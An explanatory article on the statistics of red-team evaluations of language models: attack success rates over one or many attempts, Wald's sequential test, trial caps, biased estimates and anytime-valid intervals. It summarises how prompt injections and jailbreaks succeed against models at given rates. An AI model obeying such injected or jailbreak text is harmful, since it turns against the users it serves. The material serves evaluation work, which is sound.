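# Sequential Early Stopping and Judge Cascades for Red-Team Evaluations of Language Models

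## What repeated red-team evaluation measures and what it costs

Red teaming a language model means attacking it to find behaviour that its developer wants to prevent, such as giving instructions for a crime or, when acting as an agent, obeying a command hidden in a web page. Human testers still do some of this by hand, but much of it is now automated. A program sends the model a collection of attacks, repeating each one many times, and a second model judges whether each response counts as a success for the attacker. The result is usually the percentage of responses judged successful.

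Repetition makes the percentage more reliable and the evaluation more expensive. Two techniques reduce the expense. Sequential early stopping stops repeating an attack once the results are sufficient. A judge cascade uses a cheap judge to label every response and passes only the uncertain ones to an expensive judge. Both techniques can change the resulting percentage, so it matters exactly what that percentage measures.

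### One trial

The target is the model or agent under test. An attack is one adversarial test case, such as a forbidden request in a particular disguise, and a trial is one run of one attack. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial as a pipeline. An attacker produces the adversarial prompt, the target responds, and the judge takes the original request and the response and returns 1 or 0. A 1 is a breach, meaning that the target did what the attack was designed to make it do.

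The attacker may be a stored prompt or another language model that writes a new wording for every trial. When the target is an agent, a single trial can involve many steps, because the agent may read documents and call tools before there is anything to judge.

An attack's breach rate is the probability that a single trial of it is a breach. Evaluators can't observe this probability directly, so they estimate it from repeated trials. If 5 of 50 trials are breaches, the estimate is 10%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

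### Why one trial per attack misleads

A language model normally picks each token of its answer at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how far the choice strays from the most likely token. The model may therefore refuse a prompt in one trial and comply with it in the next. Answers vary even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12% to 58% of responses were identical from one run to the next. The computer processes prompts in batches, and the make-up of a batch changes the order of the arithmetic. This can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges. Between 1.0% and 4.3% of the verdicts flipped. The flips almost cancelled out in the average, so the summary figures varied much less than the verdicts on single prompts.

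Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, tested four models on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH safety benchmark. Broadwater sampled each model's response to each prompt three times in one run and 100 times in the other, all at temperature 0. With three samples per prompt, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B scored almost the same, 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1, but with 100 samples their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%.

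Repetition alone doesn't raise the expected failure rate, because the average of three trials and the average of 100 have the same expected value. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. The shallow score gives half credit to a response that avoids direct harmful instructions without clearly refusing, while the failure rate counts the same response as a full failure. But applying the shallow scoring to Broadwater's 100-sample labels gives about 0.92 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.88 for Gemma, still well below the reported scores. The paper does not explain this remaining difference, which is larger than chance would readily produce over 270 responses.

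Another result from the same experiment is more reliable. For all four models, a smaller share of prompts had no failures in the 100-sample run than in the three-sample run. This drop is expected. If trials are independent, an attack with a 2% breach rate has a 94% chance of producing no breach in three trials, so three clean trials are weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. Over 100 trials, that chance falls to 13%.

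The number of trials needed depends on how rare a breach one wants to detect. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that a single sample misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommended at least three samples per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for deployment decisions. Those numbers suit prompts whose outcome often varies between trials. If a prompt causes a breach only 2% of the time, ten trials would still show no breach about 82% of the time.

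### Success on one attempt and within many

Published results usually speak of an attack success rate, or ASR. ASR@1 is the expected share of attacks that succeed when each gets one attempt, which is the same as the suite's breach rate, the average of the breach rates of all its attacks. ASR@N is the expected share that succeed at least once within N attempts. For a single attack with breach rate p and independent trials, the probability of at least one breach in N trials is

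1 − (1 − p)^N

and ASR@N is the average of this quantity over the suite.

An attack's success rate on one attempt can be far below its success rate over many. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces figures for prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong injections against that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100.

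The success rate for a single attempt is not enough to calculate the rate for many attempts. If every attack on Opus 4.5 had had the same 4.7% breach rate and attempts were independent, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded more than 99% of the time. The observed rate was 63%, as one would expect if some attacks work often and others almost never. For the same reason, the ranking of two attack methods can change as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that a method that makes small random changes to the prompt did worse than another method, ADV-LLM, on one attempt but better by the fifteenth.

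### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) treat this question most thoroughly in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a NeurIPS position paper. They view an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability and give two conditions that together make comparing ASRs meaningful. The underlying probabilities must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each ASR must validly measure its own probability.

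Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of a failure of coherence is a study that reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own jailbreak (a method for getting a model to drop its refusals) and 0.31 for a competing one. The study sampled 392 responses per prompt for its own method and counted a success if the most promising response passed the judge, but it sampled only one response per prompt for the competing method. With 392 attempts, a prompt that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once with probability 0.98, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain prompts, with no jailbreak, 50 times each to Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature. The model complied at least once on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, although with a different judge.

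The result of a red-team evaluation depends as much on the set of attacks as on the number of attempts. One widely used set has ten prompts on political activities that supposedly violate OpenAI's usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked them against the policy and found that complying would be a clear violation for one prompt, borderline for seven, and harmless for two. The result also depends on the setting in which the target runs. VentureBeat, citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, while the success rate on a single attempt was 17.8% when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards.

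An attack's measured success rate also depends on the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that succeeded on 24% of prompts against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when judged by fixed rules. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, reversing the order of the two models. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applies eight evaluators to identical outputs and reports a similar reversal in one comparison, though its experiments cover only two open-weight models and two attacks. Even with one judge and one set of labels, the result depends on which labels count as failures. In Broadwater's data, Gemma fails 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B if incoherent text counts as a failure, and 11 times as often if it doesn't.

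*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) objects that Chouldechova and colleagues offer only a qualitative diagnosis and give no measure of how much evidence is missing. That is fair, but evaluators should still compare two rates only if they share an attempt budget, an attack set and a judge, and should check that the judge makes the same errors on both sides. *Application*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, adds that evaluators should always report how they combined the attempts. Developers do not yet follow a common practice. According to VentureBeat's comparison of their safety documents, Anthropic reports one of its prompt-injection tests at 1, 10 and 100 attempts and others at 1 and 200, while OpenAI gives a single score.

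Early stopping makes it harder to keep the attempt budget equal across attacks. In a fixed-n run, the ordinary baseline, every attack gets the same preset number of trials. A run that stops early may give one attack 6 trials and another 50. The share of attacks with at least one observed breach may then not be an ASR@N for any N.

### Finding, deciding and estimating

Whether an attack has had enough trials depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

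Some red teaming is meant only to find an example of bad behaviour, which Chouldechova and colleagues call an existence proof. One breach is enough to show the developer that something needs fixing.

Other evaluations are run to decide whether an attack's breach rate is acceptable. This requires a limit, say 5%, and enough trials to tell whether the rate is above or below it. If 20 of the first 25 trials are breaches, the rate is clearly above the limit, even though it could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. If the true rate is 4%, several hundred trials may not be enough to show that it is below the limit. The sequential probability ratio test, or SPRT, is a stopping rule for such decisions that compares two candidate breach rates after every trial.

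An evaluator who wants to publish the breach rate, or track it from one model version to the next, has to keep testing until the margin of error is small enough, even if an early run of breaches would already settle a decision.

The simplest stopping rule is to end an attack's trials at the first breach, which works well for finding examples of breaches. With a cap of 50 trials, an attack with a 10% breach rate needs about 10 on average. An attack that never succeeds still needs all 50, so the rule saves fewer trials as targets become more robust. The rule also preserves ASR@50, since one breach is enough to count the attack as successful within 50 attempts.

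Failing an attack on its first breach is a bad decision rule because it can often raise false alarms, which means failing attacks whose true breach rate is acceptable. For example, if an attack has a true breach rate of 1% and the limit is 5%, 50 independent trials have a 39.5% chance of producing at least one breach and therefore a false alarm.

If an evaluator stops at the first breach and estimates the breach rate as one divided by the number of trials, the result is too high on average. Without a cap on the number of trials, the expected estimate is −p ln p / (1 − p), where p is the true rate. For a true rate of 10%, that is about 26%. One run in ten ends after a single trial, with an estimate of 100%, and the lower estimates from longer runs do not bring the average back down to 10%.

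### The cost

The cost of an evaluation is a sum over its attacks:

total cost = Σᵢ nᵢ × (aᵢ + tᵢ + jᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of trials of attack i, and aᵢ, tᵢ and jᵢ are the average costs per trial of the attacker, the target and the judge. The attacker cost is close to zero for stored prompts and can be large when a model writes a new prompt for each trial. The formula leaves out one-off work, such as writing the attacks and checking the judge against human labels.

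A fixed-n run with 200 attacks and 50 trials of each requires 10,000 target calls and 10,000 judge calls, if each trial needs one of each. In Broadwater's experiment, an average trial used about 900 tokens each for the target and the judge, so a run of this size would use about 18 million tokens, half of them for judging. Broadwater reports a cost of about $0.95 per model for 225 prompts at 50 samples each, against $0.06 at three samples each. At the 50-sample price, 10,000 trials would cost less than a dollar. Savings that small don't justify a stopping rule, but early stopping and judge cascades are worth the trouble when the target is an agent that works for many steps, or when the judge is a large model reading long transcripts.

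Early stopping reduces the number of trials nᵢ, and each avoided trial saves the attacker, target and judge costs. A judge cascade sends only some responses to the expensive judge, which lowers the average judge cost jᵢ but leaves nᵢ unchanged.

Whether early stopping or a judge cascade saves more depends on the prices. For illustration, suppose the prompts are stored, a target run costs 20 cents and a judgment costs 5 cents. The 10,000 trials then cost $2,500, and even a free judge would save only $500. If a target run costs 2 cents and a judgment 10 cents, the total is $1,200, of which $1,000 is for judging.

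## The sequential probability ratio test applied to one attack

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) in the 1940s for industrial quality control, where an inspector has to accept or reject a batch of goods without testing more items than necessary. In red teaming, the attack corresponds to the batch and a breach to a defective item.

Before the first trial, the evaluator chooses an acceptable breach rate p0, a higher, unacceptable rate p1, and two error limits, α and β. The limit α is the largest tolerable probability of a false alarm when the true rate is p0. The limit β is the largest tolerable probability of passing the attack (a missed breach) when the true rate is p1.

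The test compares how probable the results so far would be under each of the two rates. If p0 is 5% and p1 is 20%, a breach is four times as probable under p1, so each breach multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by four. A clean trial multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. The test's score is the logarithm of this ratio and starts at zero. A breach adds ln(p1/p0), and a clean trial adds ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)), which is negative. The model fails on the attack if the score reaches the upper boundary, ln((1 − β)/α), and passes if it reaches the lower boundary, ln(β/(1 − α)).

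```
score = 0
for trial = 1 to cap:
    run the attack once and judge the response
    if breach:
        score = score + ln(p1 / p0)
    else:
        score = score + ln((1 - p1) / (1 - p0))
    if score >= ln((1 - beta) / alpha):  return FAIL
    if score <= ln(beta / (1 - alpha)):  return PASS
return UNDECIDED
```

### An example with rates of 5% and 20%

Suppose p0 is 5%, p1 is 20%, and both error limits are 5%. The numbers in this example are calculated for illustration, not measured. A breach then adds 1.386 to the score, a clean trial subtracts 0.172, and the boundaries are +2.944 and −2.944.

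If the attack never succeeds, the score is −2.92 after 17 trials and −3.09 after 18, so the test stops at trial 18 with a pass. If the first three trials are all breaches, the score is 2.77 after the second and 4.16 after the third, so the test stops at trial 3 with a fail.

The score depends on how many breaches there have been and how many trials, but not on their order. One breach cancels about eight clean trials, so every breach postpones a pass by nine trials. An evaluator can therefore replace the logarithms with a small table:

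| Breaches so far | Pass at trial | Fail if the latest breach came by trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | – |
| 1 | 27 | – |
| 2 | 36 | – |
| 3 | 45 | 10 |
| 4 | 54 | 19 |
| 5 | 63 | 28 |
| 6 | 72 | 37 |

Evaluation software often runs trials in parallel batches. Checking the score only at the end of a batch wastes a few trials but doesn't weaken the error bounds derived in the next section. In this example, batches of nine waste no trials on attacks that pass, because every pass in the table comes after a multiple of nine trials.

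### Why the boundaries limit the errors

Wald's argument starts with a single sequence of results that ends in a fail. Its final score is at least ln((1 − β)/α), so the sequence is at least (1 − β)/α times as probable under p1 as under p0. In the example that factor is 19. Since this is true of every failing sequence, the total probability of failing the attack is also at least 19 times as high under p1 as under p0. The probability under p1 cannot exceed 1, so the probability under p0, which is the false-alarm probability, is at most 1/19, or 5.3%. The same argument applied to passing sequences limits the probability of missing a breach to 5.3%.

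If the score always landed exactly on a boundary, these inequalities would be equalities, with error rates of exactly α and β. Wald chose the boundaries on that assumption. Real scores usually jump past the boundary, which statisticians call overshoot. In the example, the third straight breach takes the score from 2.77 to 4.16. A test that overshoots has more evidence than it needed, so its error rates tend to be below the limits. Tracking the probability of every possible breach count from trial to trial gives the exact error rates. For the 5% and 20% example, these are 3.2% for false alarms and 4.5% for missed breaches.

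Wald's argument shows that the two error rates together can't exceed α + β, but one of them can slightly exceed its own limit. People often overstate this guarantee. For example, *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework that uses the SPRT to test AI agents, states that each error rate stays within its own limit, but for its limits of 5% and 10%, Wald's argument only gives bounds of 5.6% and 10.5%. An evaluator who needs both limits to hold strictly can use ln(1/α) and ln β as the boundaries instead, which makes runs slightly longer.

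### How many trials the test needs

The number of trials varies from run to run, but Wald found a simple approximation for its average. The average final score equals the average number of trials multiplied by the average change in score per trial. Ignoring overshoot, the final score is always one of the two boundary values, so when the true rate is p0,

average trials ≈ [(1 − α) ln(β/(1 − α)) + α ln((1 − β)/α)] / [p0 ln(p1/p0) + (1 − p0) ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))]

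In the example, when the true rate is p0, the final score averages −2.65 and the change per trial averages −0.094. Dividing the first by the second gives an average of about 28 trials. When the true rate is p1, the averages are +2.65 and +0.140, which gives about 19 trials.

Runs are longest when the true rate is near 11%, because the score then has no tendency to rise or fall and reaches a boundary only by chance. The formula above would divide zero by zero here, so Wald's approximation uses squares instead. Dividing 2.944² by the average squared change of 0.238 gives about 36 trials.

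A fixed-n test of the same two rates needs about 46 trials by the usual normal approximation, but an exact binomial calculation shows that 46 is too few to keep both errors within 5%. With 46 trials, the false-alarm rate is 7.9% if five or more breaches count as a fail, and the missed-breach rate is 8.0% if six or more do. The smallest number of trials that meets the limit is 50. With 50 trials and a fail at six or more breaches, the false-alarm rate is 3.8% and the missed-breach rate is 4.8%.

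| True breach rate | SPRT, Wald's approximation | SPRT, exact | Fixed-n, normal approximation | Fixed-n, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28 | 31 | 46 | 50 |
| 11% | 36 | 44 | 46 | 50 |
| 20% | 19 | 23 | 46 | 50 |

Wald's figures for the expected number of trials are too low because they ignore overshoot. By the exact figures, the SPRT saves 39% of the trials at a 5% breach rate and 55% at a 20% breach rate, but only about 12% when the breach rate is near 11%.

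Overshoot also lowers the error rates, so the extra trials are not all wasted. In *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, Balsubramani (2026) computed Wald's test exactly for purchase and site-visit rates from an e-mail marketing experiment. The test's average length was 0.1% to 0.8% above the theoretical minimum for the error rates it achieved. The largest part of its excess over the classical limit arose because the test was more accurate than its nominal error limits required. In the 5% and 20% example, the test averages 22.6 trials at a true rate of 20%, and the minimum for the error rates it achieves is about 22.2.

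### What the optimality result covers

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with both error rates at least as low as the SPRT's, including any fixed-n test, needs fewer trials on average at either p0 or p1. This result is unusually strong because a single test minimises both averages. But the theorem covers only two exact rates, which statisticians call simple hypotheses, and a real attack can have any rate.

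Wrong verdicts are less likely when the breach rate lies outside the range between the two chosen values. An attack with a 2% breach rate is even less likely to fail than one at 5%, and an attack with a 40% rate is even less likely to pass than one at 20%.

The test's error guarantees don't cover breach rates between p0 and p1. In the example, an attack with an 11% breach rate fails slightly less than half the time, and by Wald's approximation an attack with a 15% rate passes about one time in five. A pass therefore means that the results were at least 19 times as probable at a 5% breach rate as at 20%, not that the breach rate is below 5%.

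The SPRT is also not guaranteed to stop early when an attack's true success rate lies between the two rates. With tight error limits, it can even take more trials on average than a fixed-n test. If both limits are 0.1%, Wald's approximation gives an average of about 200 trials for an attack with a success rate near 11%, while a fixed-n test needs about 162 by the normal approximation.

An evaluator who finds the gap between 5% and 20% too wide can lower p1, but the test then needs more trials. With p1 at 10% and the same 5% error limits, an attack needs 55 clean trials in a row to pass. The test takes approximately 159 trials on average at the acceptable rate of 5% and 128 at the unacceptable rate of 10%, compared with 290 for a fixed-n test. Very low thresholds require many more trials.

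The test also assumes that trials are independent and that the breach rate stays the same throughout the run. Bhardwaj notes that tests of AI agents can violate this if a provider returns cached answers to identical inputs or updates the model during a run. Suppose an attack has a 20% breach rate, but the provider caches the first response and returns it in every later trial. The first response is clean 80% of the time, and the test then passes the attack after 18 clean trials. The missed-breach rate is therefore 80% instead of 5%.

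*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives a similar counterexample for false certification. It uses an anytime-valid test, whose error guarantee holds no matter when the test is stopped, and shows that the SPRT's likelihood ratio is a special case of that test's running total. In the example, the first trial has a 50% chance of success and every later trial repeats its result. The test should wrongly certify this system at most 5% of the time, but it does so half the time, after only eight successes.

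### Capping the number of trials

The SPRT eventually stops with probability 1, but no fixed number of trials is certain to be enough. Evaluators have budgets, so they cap the number of trials, which changes the test's error rates. The size of the change depends on how they handle attacks that are still undecided at the cap.

Suppose the evaluator in the 5% and 20% example stops testing each attack by trial 50. Exact calculation shows that the test is then still undecided for 12% of attacks with a 5% breach rate, 31% of those with a rate near 11%, and 8% of those with a 20% rate. The evaluator could report the undecided attacks as inconclusive, pass them all, fail them all, or decide each by the sign of its score, which at trial 50 means failing an attack with six or more breaches.

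| Treatment of undecided attacks | False alarms at 5% | Missed breaches at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, so none remain | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| Pass them at trial 50 | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| Fail them at trial 50 | 14.7% | 3.9% |
| Use the sign of the score at trial 50 | 4.7% | 6.3% |
| Report them as inconclusive at trial 50 | 3.0% | 3.9% |

Counting undecided attacks as passes is the worst choice for safety, since it nearly triples the missed-breach rate. It is also an easy coding mistake, for example by treating every attack that didn't fail as a pass. Deciding by the sign of the score is much better but still misses more breaches than the 5% limit allows. Raising the cap to 63 trials fixes this, with error rates of 4.6% and 4.9%.

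Reporting undecided attacks as inconclusive keeps both error rates low. The number of inconclusive attacks is also useful, because the most likely reason for an inconclusive result is a breach rate between p0 and p1. The evaluator must count these attacks, because reporting only the share of decided attacks that failed would omit many attacks with intermediate breach rates.

A cap helps by removing the longest runs. With a cap of 50 trials, an attack near 11% takes about 33 on average instead of 44.

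### AgentAssay's 78% saving

AgentAssay tests whether an agent has regressed, or become worse, after a change to its model, prompt or tools. It measures successes, whereas a red-team evaluation measures breaches, so a high rate is good rather than bad. The agent is acceptable if its pass rate is at least θ, and unacceptable if the rate is at most θ − δ. The test uses the same boundaries as Wald's. AgentAssay's general scheme of verdicts also includes "inconclusive" for cases where the evidence is insufficient.

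Bhardwaj compared several methods on ten combinations of a language model and a task, with 25 repetitions of each. The SPRT used 22 trials on average, while the fixed-n method always used 100.

The standard deviation of the number of trials was zero because every agent had a pass rate of 100% on every task. With no failures, each trial changes the score by the same amount, so every run with the same settings ends at the same trial. The shortest run that can end in a pass is 22 trials here, compared with 18 in the 5% and 20% example, and an agent that sometimes fails would usually need more trials to pass.

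The experiment also gives no information about errors, because the pass rate never fell. The fixed-n test and the SPRT both use only the pass rate, and the paper reports a detection power of 0.00 for each. It reports a power of 0.86 for a separate method that compares detailed records of behaviour, such as which tools the agent used, but that figure measures sensitivity to changes in behaviour that left the pass rate at 100%. Bhardwaj says that the SPRT used fewer trials while maintaining the same error guarantees. However, those guarantees come from Wald's theory, and the experiment had no failing agent on which to check them. Experiments with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation, and the paper lists adversarial settings among those it did not test.

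A baseline of 100 trials is a reasonable size for the kind of fixed-n test the paper describes. But a fixed-n run can also stop early, as soon as the remaining trials can't change its verdict. In the 5% and 20% example, the 50-trial test can stop at the sixth breach or the 45th clean trial. This reduces its average to about 47 trials at a 5% breach rate and about 30 at 20%, compared with 31 and 23 for the SPRT. Comparing the SPRT with a fixed-n run that continues after its verdict is settled exaggerates the SPRT's advantage, especially for attacks that often succeed.

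The paper's worked example is less reliable than its experiment. It tests a 90% pass rate against 80%, with a 5% limit on false alarms and a 10% limit on missed regressions. It reports an average of 52 trials for an acceptable agent and 34 for one that has regressed, compared with 109 for a fixed-n test. With a sign error corrected, the paper's formulas give about 54 trials for either agent and about 190 for the fixed-n test. The 190 is too high because its formula includes a factor of two meant for comparing two measured rates, while the SPRT here compares one agent with a fixed threshold. A one-sided fixed-n test against that threshold needs about 101 trials by the normal approximation. The SPRT therefore reduces the average number of trials by a little under half for both agents, compared with the 52% and 69% reductions in the paper.

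Bhardwaj also proposes a warm start, in which results from an earlier test set the starting score for the next one. Bhardwaj says that if the earlier results come from a different version of the agent, the errors increase by a factor that stays small with up to about 20 earlier trials. But under the paper's formula, the error could grow by a factor of 10.5 in the 90% against 80% example. There, 20 earlier successes give a starting score of −2.36, which is already past the pass boundary of −2.25, so the new version would pass without a single trial. A red-team evaluation of a new model version has to start from zero for its verdict to be evidence about that version.

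### The comparison of 58 and 184 trials

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* reports another large saving. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that the SPRT would need roughly 58 sessions to certify that an agent's success rate is above 85% when its true rate is 95%, with a 5% limit on false certification. A fixed-n test would need 184, so the saving would be 68%. Both session counts come from formulas, not an experiment.

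The 184 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. That many sessions guarantee an estimate within 10 percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence, whatever that rate is. An evaluator who wants to publish the rate may need such a guarantee. But the SPRT only decides between 85% and 95% and doesn't estimate the rate as accurately, so the two numbers are session counts for different tasks.

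A fixed-n test that decides between 85% and 95%, with both error rates at 5%, needs about 89 sessions by the normal approximation, so 58 sessions is about 35% fewer. The 58 comes from a simplified formula that leaves out β. At the same error rates, Wald's full approximation gives about 52 sessions for an agent at 95% and 38 for one at 85%, which are 42% and 58% fewer than the fixed-n test needs.

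Bhardwaj and colleagues add that the gap widens to about 300 sessions versus 18,445 for an accuracy of one percentage point. The 300 matches their SPRT formula for an agent that never fails and a threshold of 99%. This case is easy because a single failure would be strong evidence against such an agent. The same formula gives about 7,500 sessions for a true rate of 86% and a threshold of 85%, which are also one point apart.

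## Stopping when the breach rate must be estimated

An SPRT gives the evaluator a verdict and a count of breaches and trials. Dividing the breaches by the trials gives a biased estimate of the attack's breach rate, because the trial results determined when the test stopped.

### The bias in a stopped test

In the previous section's example, with rates of 5% and 20%, an attack whose first three trials are all breaches fails at trial 3, and its ratio of breaches to trials is 100%. If its true rate is 20%, this happens in 0.8% of runs. In another 31% of runs, the third breach comes between trials 4 and 10, and the ratio is between 75% and 30%. These estimates are all too high, and the test stops before the later trials that would have lowered them. By contrast, an attack that passes after 18 trials without a breach gets an estimate of 0%.

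Averaged over all possible runs, the estimate is about 27% for an attack with a true rate of 20%, and about 4% for one with a true rate of 5%. The test therefore exaggerates the difference between strong and weak attacks. In a suite with equal numbers of the two kinds, the true breach rate is 12.5%, but the estimates average about 16%. Dividing all breaches by all trials gives about 11%, which is too low because the weaker attacks run longer and so count for more.

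The share of attacks that breach on their first trial is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the suite's breach rate, because the stopping rule doesn't affect the first trial. To reduce the noise, an evaluator can consider every order of results that would have stopped an attack's test at the same trial with the same number of breaches, and use the fraction that start with a breach as the estimate for that attack. For an attack that fails on its third breach at trial n, with n no more than 10, this fraction is 2/(n − 1). At trial 10 the estimate is 22% instead of the observed 30%, but at trial 3 it is still 100%. An unbiased estimate is right only on average over many attacks, so the evaluator needs an interval for a single attack.

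### Why repeated checks break an ordinary interval

95% confidence intervals contain the true breach rate in 95% of evaluations if the number of trials is fixed in advance. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, note that this guarantee can fail when the evaluator uses the results to decide when to stop. Each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true rate. For normally distributed averages and equally spaced checks, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 14% with five checks and 25% with twenty, and it approaches 100% as the number of checks grows. An evaluator who stops as soon as the whole interval lies above 5% tends to stop when the estimate is too high by chance.

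A rule that stops when the interval is narrow enough can fail even faster. The textbook interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With no breaches, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% after a single clean trial.

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, use a correction from clinical trials. The evaluator sets the number of checks in advance and applies the same stricter cut-off at each one, chosen to keep the chance of an error across all the checks at 5%. With five checks, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to about 2.41, which makes each interval 23% wider.

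Arviv and colleagues applied the method to stored results for 206 vision-language models, each tested on about 14,400 examples. Stopping once the interval reached ±2.5 points required 20% of the examples. A ±2-point interval required about 30%, and a ±1.5-point interval about half. The abstract gives 2.5 points as the interval's width, but the graph shows that it is half the width.

Most of the 80% saving comes from accepting a less precise answer than the full benchmark's interval of about ±1.35 points. A fixed-n run planned for ±2.5 points would have saved a similar amount, but only if the evaluator had known in advance how much the scores would vary, which sequential checking doesn't require. Sequential checking saves less when comparing two models with close scores. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the full benchmark.

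The method also assumes that averages are roughly normally distributed. This is reasonable for Arviv and colleagues, who start with 600 examples and add 100 at a time, but it is a poor assumption for one attack with 50 trials and two breaches.

### Confidence sequences and e-processes

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each trial, built so that with 95% probability all of them contain the true rate. The evaluator can check after every trial and stop for any reason, without planning the number of checks.

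The usual way to build one is with an e-process. For a given hypothesis, such as "this attack's breach rate is 5%", an e-process is a running total that starts at 1 and never goes below zero. If the hypothesis is true, the total's average value when the evaluator stops is at most 1, whatever the stopping rule. The total then behaves like a gambler's money in a game with fair or unfavourable odds, where no rule for when to quit produces a profit on average.

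The SPRT's likelihood ratio is an e-process for the acceptable breach rate. In the 5% and 20% example, if the true rate is 5%, each trial multiplies the ratio by an average of 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1.

Ville's inequality limits how often an e-process can grow large when its hypothesis is true:

P(the e-process ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To prove this, suppose the evaluator stops the first time the total reaches 1/α. The total's average value at stopping is then at least 1/α times the probability of reaching 1/α. Since that average can't exceed 1, the probability can't exceed α. With α at 5%, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

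The evaluator turns this into an interval by running a separate e-process for every candidate breach rate and keeping the candidates whose totals have never reached 20. The interval excludes the true rate only if that rate's total reaches 20, which has a probability of at most 5% over the whole run.

For breach rates the calculation can be done in one line. Take the likelihood ratio of every possible alternative rate against the candidate p, and average these ratios with equal weight. The average is itself an e-process. After s breaches in n trials, it is still below 1/α for every p that satisfies

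(n + 1) × C(n, s) × p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s) > α

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s trials out of n. These values of p form the interval. With α at 5%, three straight breaches give an interval from 23% to 100%, and 18 clean trials give 0% to 28%. Five breaches in 50 trials give 1.6% to 28.8%, compared with 3.3% to 21.8% for an exact interval that is valid only if the 50 trials were planned. The extra width is the price of being able to stop at any time.

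An evaluator can therefore stop when the SPRT reaches a verdict and publish this interval with it. If all three trials were breaches, reporting "Failed, with a breach rate between 23% and 100%" is more honest than giving the rate only as 100%, which would be misleading after so few trials.

Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, gives a simpler formula. The paper is about how often a model gives invalid answers to a question, but the formula applies to any independent yes-or-no outcome. The interval is the observed rate plus or minus

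√( ln(2 log₂(2n) / δ) / (2n) )

where δ is the permitted error probability, here 5%. This is ±24 points after 50 trials and ±12 after 200. Mohandas states that the intervals hold for all n at once. Strictly, this is false for a true rate of 50%, because in an endless run the observed rate would eventually stray outside them, but the difference is negligible at practical lengths.

The greater drawback for red teaming is that the width does not depend on the breach rate. With Mohandas's formula, an evaluator needs about 1,220 clean trials in a row to show that an attack's breach rate is below 5%, compared with 158 using the averaged likelihood ratio. Both are far more than the 18 clean trials the SPRT needs for a pass, because the SPRT only has to distinguish a 5% rate from a 20% rate.

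### Saving labels with a cheap surrogate

*CELEUS* (2026) combines e-processes with provisional scores from a surrogate, usually a much smaller model. The evaluator runs the target on every input in a large pool, and the surrogate scores each output. The evaluator then draws outputs at random, favouring those whose provisional score is likely to be wrong, and gets a real label for each, which may come from a human or a strong judge.

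Each new label produces an estimate of the breach rate for the whole pool, which combines the labels collected so far with the provisional scores of all the other outputs and adds a correction. The correction is the gap between the new label and its provisional score, divided by the product of the pool size and the probability of drawing that output. Dividing by the probability compensates for drawing doubtful outputs more often, so the estimate is right on average even if the surrogate is bad. A bad surrogate makes the estimates noisier and the run longer, but the interval is still valid. An e-process for each candidate rate uses these estimates as its bets, and labelling stops when the interval is narrow enough.

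On three classification and question-answering benchmarks, *CELEUS* reached a 95% interval 5 points wide with 54% to 62% fewer labels than a standard e-process with uniform random sampling. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, it used 3,242 labels from a pool of 115,700, while the standard method used 8,144. A version with uniform sampling and no surrogate used 37% to 46% fewer labels than the standard method, so more than half of the saving came from better use of the labels and the rest from the surrogate's guesses. Hsu and Shekhar's experiments used past models' results to choose the next question, but uniform sampling sometimes did better.

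The paper also tests Cer-Eval, an earlier method without an anytime-valid guarantee, which uses the same results to group the test items and to calculate its interval. In simulations, Cer-Eval's intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time at stopping, against a nominal 5%. Intervals from the methods based on e-processes missed it 2% to 3% of the time.

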